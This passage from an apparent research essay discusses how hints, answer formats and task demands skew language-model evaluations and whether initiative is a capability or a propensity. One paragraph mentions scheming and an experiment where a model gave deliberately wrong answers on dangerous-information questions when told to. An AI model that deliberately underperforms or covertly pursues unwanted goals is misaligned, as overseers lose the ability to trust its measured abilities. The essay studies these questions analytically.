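One test is to withdraw the help, as Keeney, Cannizzo and Flavell did with the children they had told to rehearse. A language model could play three games in one conversation, with the hint in the prompt only during the second. If the model still asks in the third game, it may be using the record of the second as an example. A second group of conversations should omit the hint from all three games, because the model might also improve with practice. Removing both the hint and the record should return the model's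 average score to the default. If it doesn't, something else has changed, such as the difficulty of the games or the version of the model.

### Comparing people, large models and small models

The same problems affect comparisons between different test-takers, because the default version of a task may give one more help than another. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case that Lampinen examined in 2023. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people did better than language models on sentences with one clause inside another, where the verb must agree with a distant subject. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had seen.

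The examples may have taught the models something about these sentences as well as the task itself. But practice can teach people too, so the comparison was still fairer with examples than without them.

An answer format can also help models more than people. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023), models and people answered questions either freely or with one word. People did about equally well in both formats, but the one-word format closed roughly a third of the gap between models and people, measured in log odds (a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%). The format therefore explains only part of the gap. The models tested are now several generations old.

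Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether such difficulties affect weak models more than strong ones. Task demands are difficulties that have nothing to do with the ability in question, like the wording of a question that a young child can't follow. Hu and Frank tested 13 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. None had been trained to follow instructions. They measured each ability in a more demanding and a less demanding way:

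| Ability | More demanding | Less demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies between rows of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of set answers |
| Problems with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers |
| Predicting the last word of a text | Answer a question about which word comes next | Measure the probability of the right word directly |
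| Telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones | Say which of two sentences is correct | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

In one of the problems with a tempting wrong answer, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. That answer is $3 for the coat, but the correct price is $1.50.

The gap between the two measures was significantly larger in smaller models for three of the abilities, but not for the problems with tempting answers. Hu and Frank also tested one model on digit analogies and word prediction at ten points during its training. Its ability appeared earlier on the less demanding measures.

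Guessing could explain part of the result for digit analogies. A model guessing at random will sometimes pick the right answer from a list but will almost never write the right digits. Weak models would therefore show a large gap between the two formats even if they had no hidden ability. The two language tasks are stronger evidence because both measures of grammar have the same 50% chance rate and the word-prediction test has no list of answers.

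Hu and Frank also mention a finding by West and colleagues that models often did better when they wrote answers than when they chose from a list, possibly because the wrong options were designed to be hard to reject. The effect of providing a list therefore depends partly on the wrong options in it.

Karmakar and Chatterjee found no reliable link between model size and sensitivity to wording in ten models, the largest with 7.6 billion parameters. Hu and Frank tested a wider range of sizes and a different kind of difficulty, so the two results don't contradict each other. One of the ten was a reasoning model, and its accuracy on positive and negative sentences differed by 92 points between prompts. The limit of 32 tokens per answer may have caused this difference, since a reasoning model can easily use that many before it answers.

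Some linguists doubt that the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. People can correct a misreading if they have more time, but *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) reports Katzir's argument that "further time and resources are of no use" to a language model. Reasoning models have since undermined this argument. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Muennighoff and colleagues in which the same model did better on hard mathematics and science questions when it could write a longer chain of reasoning.

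The opposite error is to treat every success as proof of ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that a model can score well on a grammar test without grammatical competence if the test allows shortcuts. Researchers who add help until a model succeeds should therefore check for shortcuts as carefully as they checked for obstacles when it failed.

### Is initiative a capability or a propensity?

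*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) distinguishes a capability, the ability to perform an act, from a propensity, a tendency to attempt it. A model may be able to ask a useful question when told to, for example, but have no tendency to ask one otherwise.

Summerfield and colleagues discuss scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers don't want. In one experiment they describe, a model gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous information after researchers told it to. They point out that this may show only that models follow instructions. They compare such studies with the sign-language lessons given to the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky and with similar projects of the time. When Herbert Terrace reviewed videos of Nim, he found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted many of the signs that had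 looked spontaneous.

By this definition, an initiative failure is a lack of propensity, because the instruction that fixes it doesn't make the model better able to carry out the step. Unlike an ability such as arithmetic, initiative can also become harmful when a model has more of it. A player who spends all eight messages on questions never persuades anyone, and Qwen completed fewer than half as many levels after it had learned to check its rules all the time.

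Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, built a way of measuring propensities around this difference. In the standard formula for a capability, the chance of success keeps rising as ability increases. In theirs, a model succeeds if its propensity falls within an ideal band. They illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5. A model that is too cautious takes the $10, and one that is too reckless tries for the $500. The formula is:

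P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper edges of the band, a sets how sharply success falls off at the edges, and A scales the formula so that its maximum is 1. With a band from −1 to 1 and a ≈ 2.7, a model with a propensity of 0 always succeeds, a model at 1 succeeds 57% of the time, and a model at 2 succeeds 7% of the time. If the upper edge is infinitely far away, the formula becomes the standard formula for a capability.

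Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities, including risk aversion and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They made the questions easy so that a lack of ability would not decide the outcome. Twelve models answered them with no special prompt and with seven prompts ranging from a strong push in one direction to a strong push in the other. In most cases the measured propensity closely followed the prompt.

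The same method could test initiative by using easy tasks and increasingly firm instructions to ask questions. But it can't always distinguish a tendency from an inability. Llama 3.2 still tended not to answer questions beyond its knowledge, even when the prompt pushed it to. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues say it may have been unable to follow the prompt or may have resisted it. The same two explanations are possible when a model ignores a hint.

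Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether knowing a model's propensities helps predict which questions it will get right. They measured how often a prediction program ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong, where guessing gives 0.5. On six benchmarks unrelated to any particular propensity, adding propensities to a list of capabilities raised this figure by only 0.019 when the program had not seen the benchmark before. When it had, the gain was 0.0015, which could be chance. The researchers expect propensities to matter more in long or social tasks, where initiative is more important, but they didn't test any.

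Initiative is arguably a capability, because someone has to recognise when a step is needed. Summerfield and colleagues argue that a system with a dangerous capability but no propensity to use it is less worrying, because a fully compliant system does what people tell it. Compliance helps only if people know what to tell the system. Whoever writes the hint "ask what the other player wants" has already worked out what information is missing, and a model that needs the hint will fail whenever its user hasn't noticed this either.

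In an explanation that supports this view, Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that models may use what they know about other minds only when a situation looks like a test of it. In some experiments, models applied reasoning about false beliefs to stories that resembled the classic test but in which the character's belief was true. A model with this weakness needs to get better at telling such situations apart, and a stronger tendency to use what it knows about other minds would not help it do so.

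Both descriptions can be right, because initiative combines a tendency to act with a judgement about when to act. Researchers can separate them by including games where asking is useful and games where it is a waste. These invented figures show how the results might differ:

| Model | Asks when it lacks information | Asks when it already has it |
|---|---|---|
| Default version | 20% | 10% |
| After a hint that only makes it more inclined to ask | 90% | 85% |
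| After a hint that improves its judgement | 90% | 10% |

Both hints would earn the same credit on a test like HIDDEN, where asking is always right. Ackerman's results suggest that, for several recent models, part of what looks like missing initiative is a judgement they can make when they are allowed to reason in writing.
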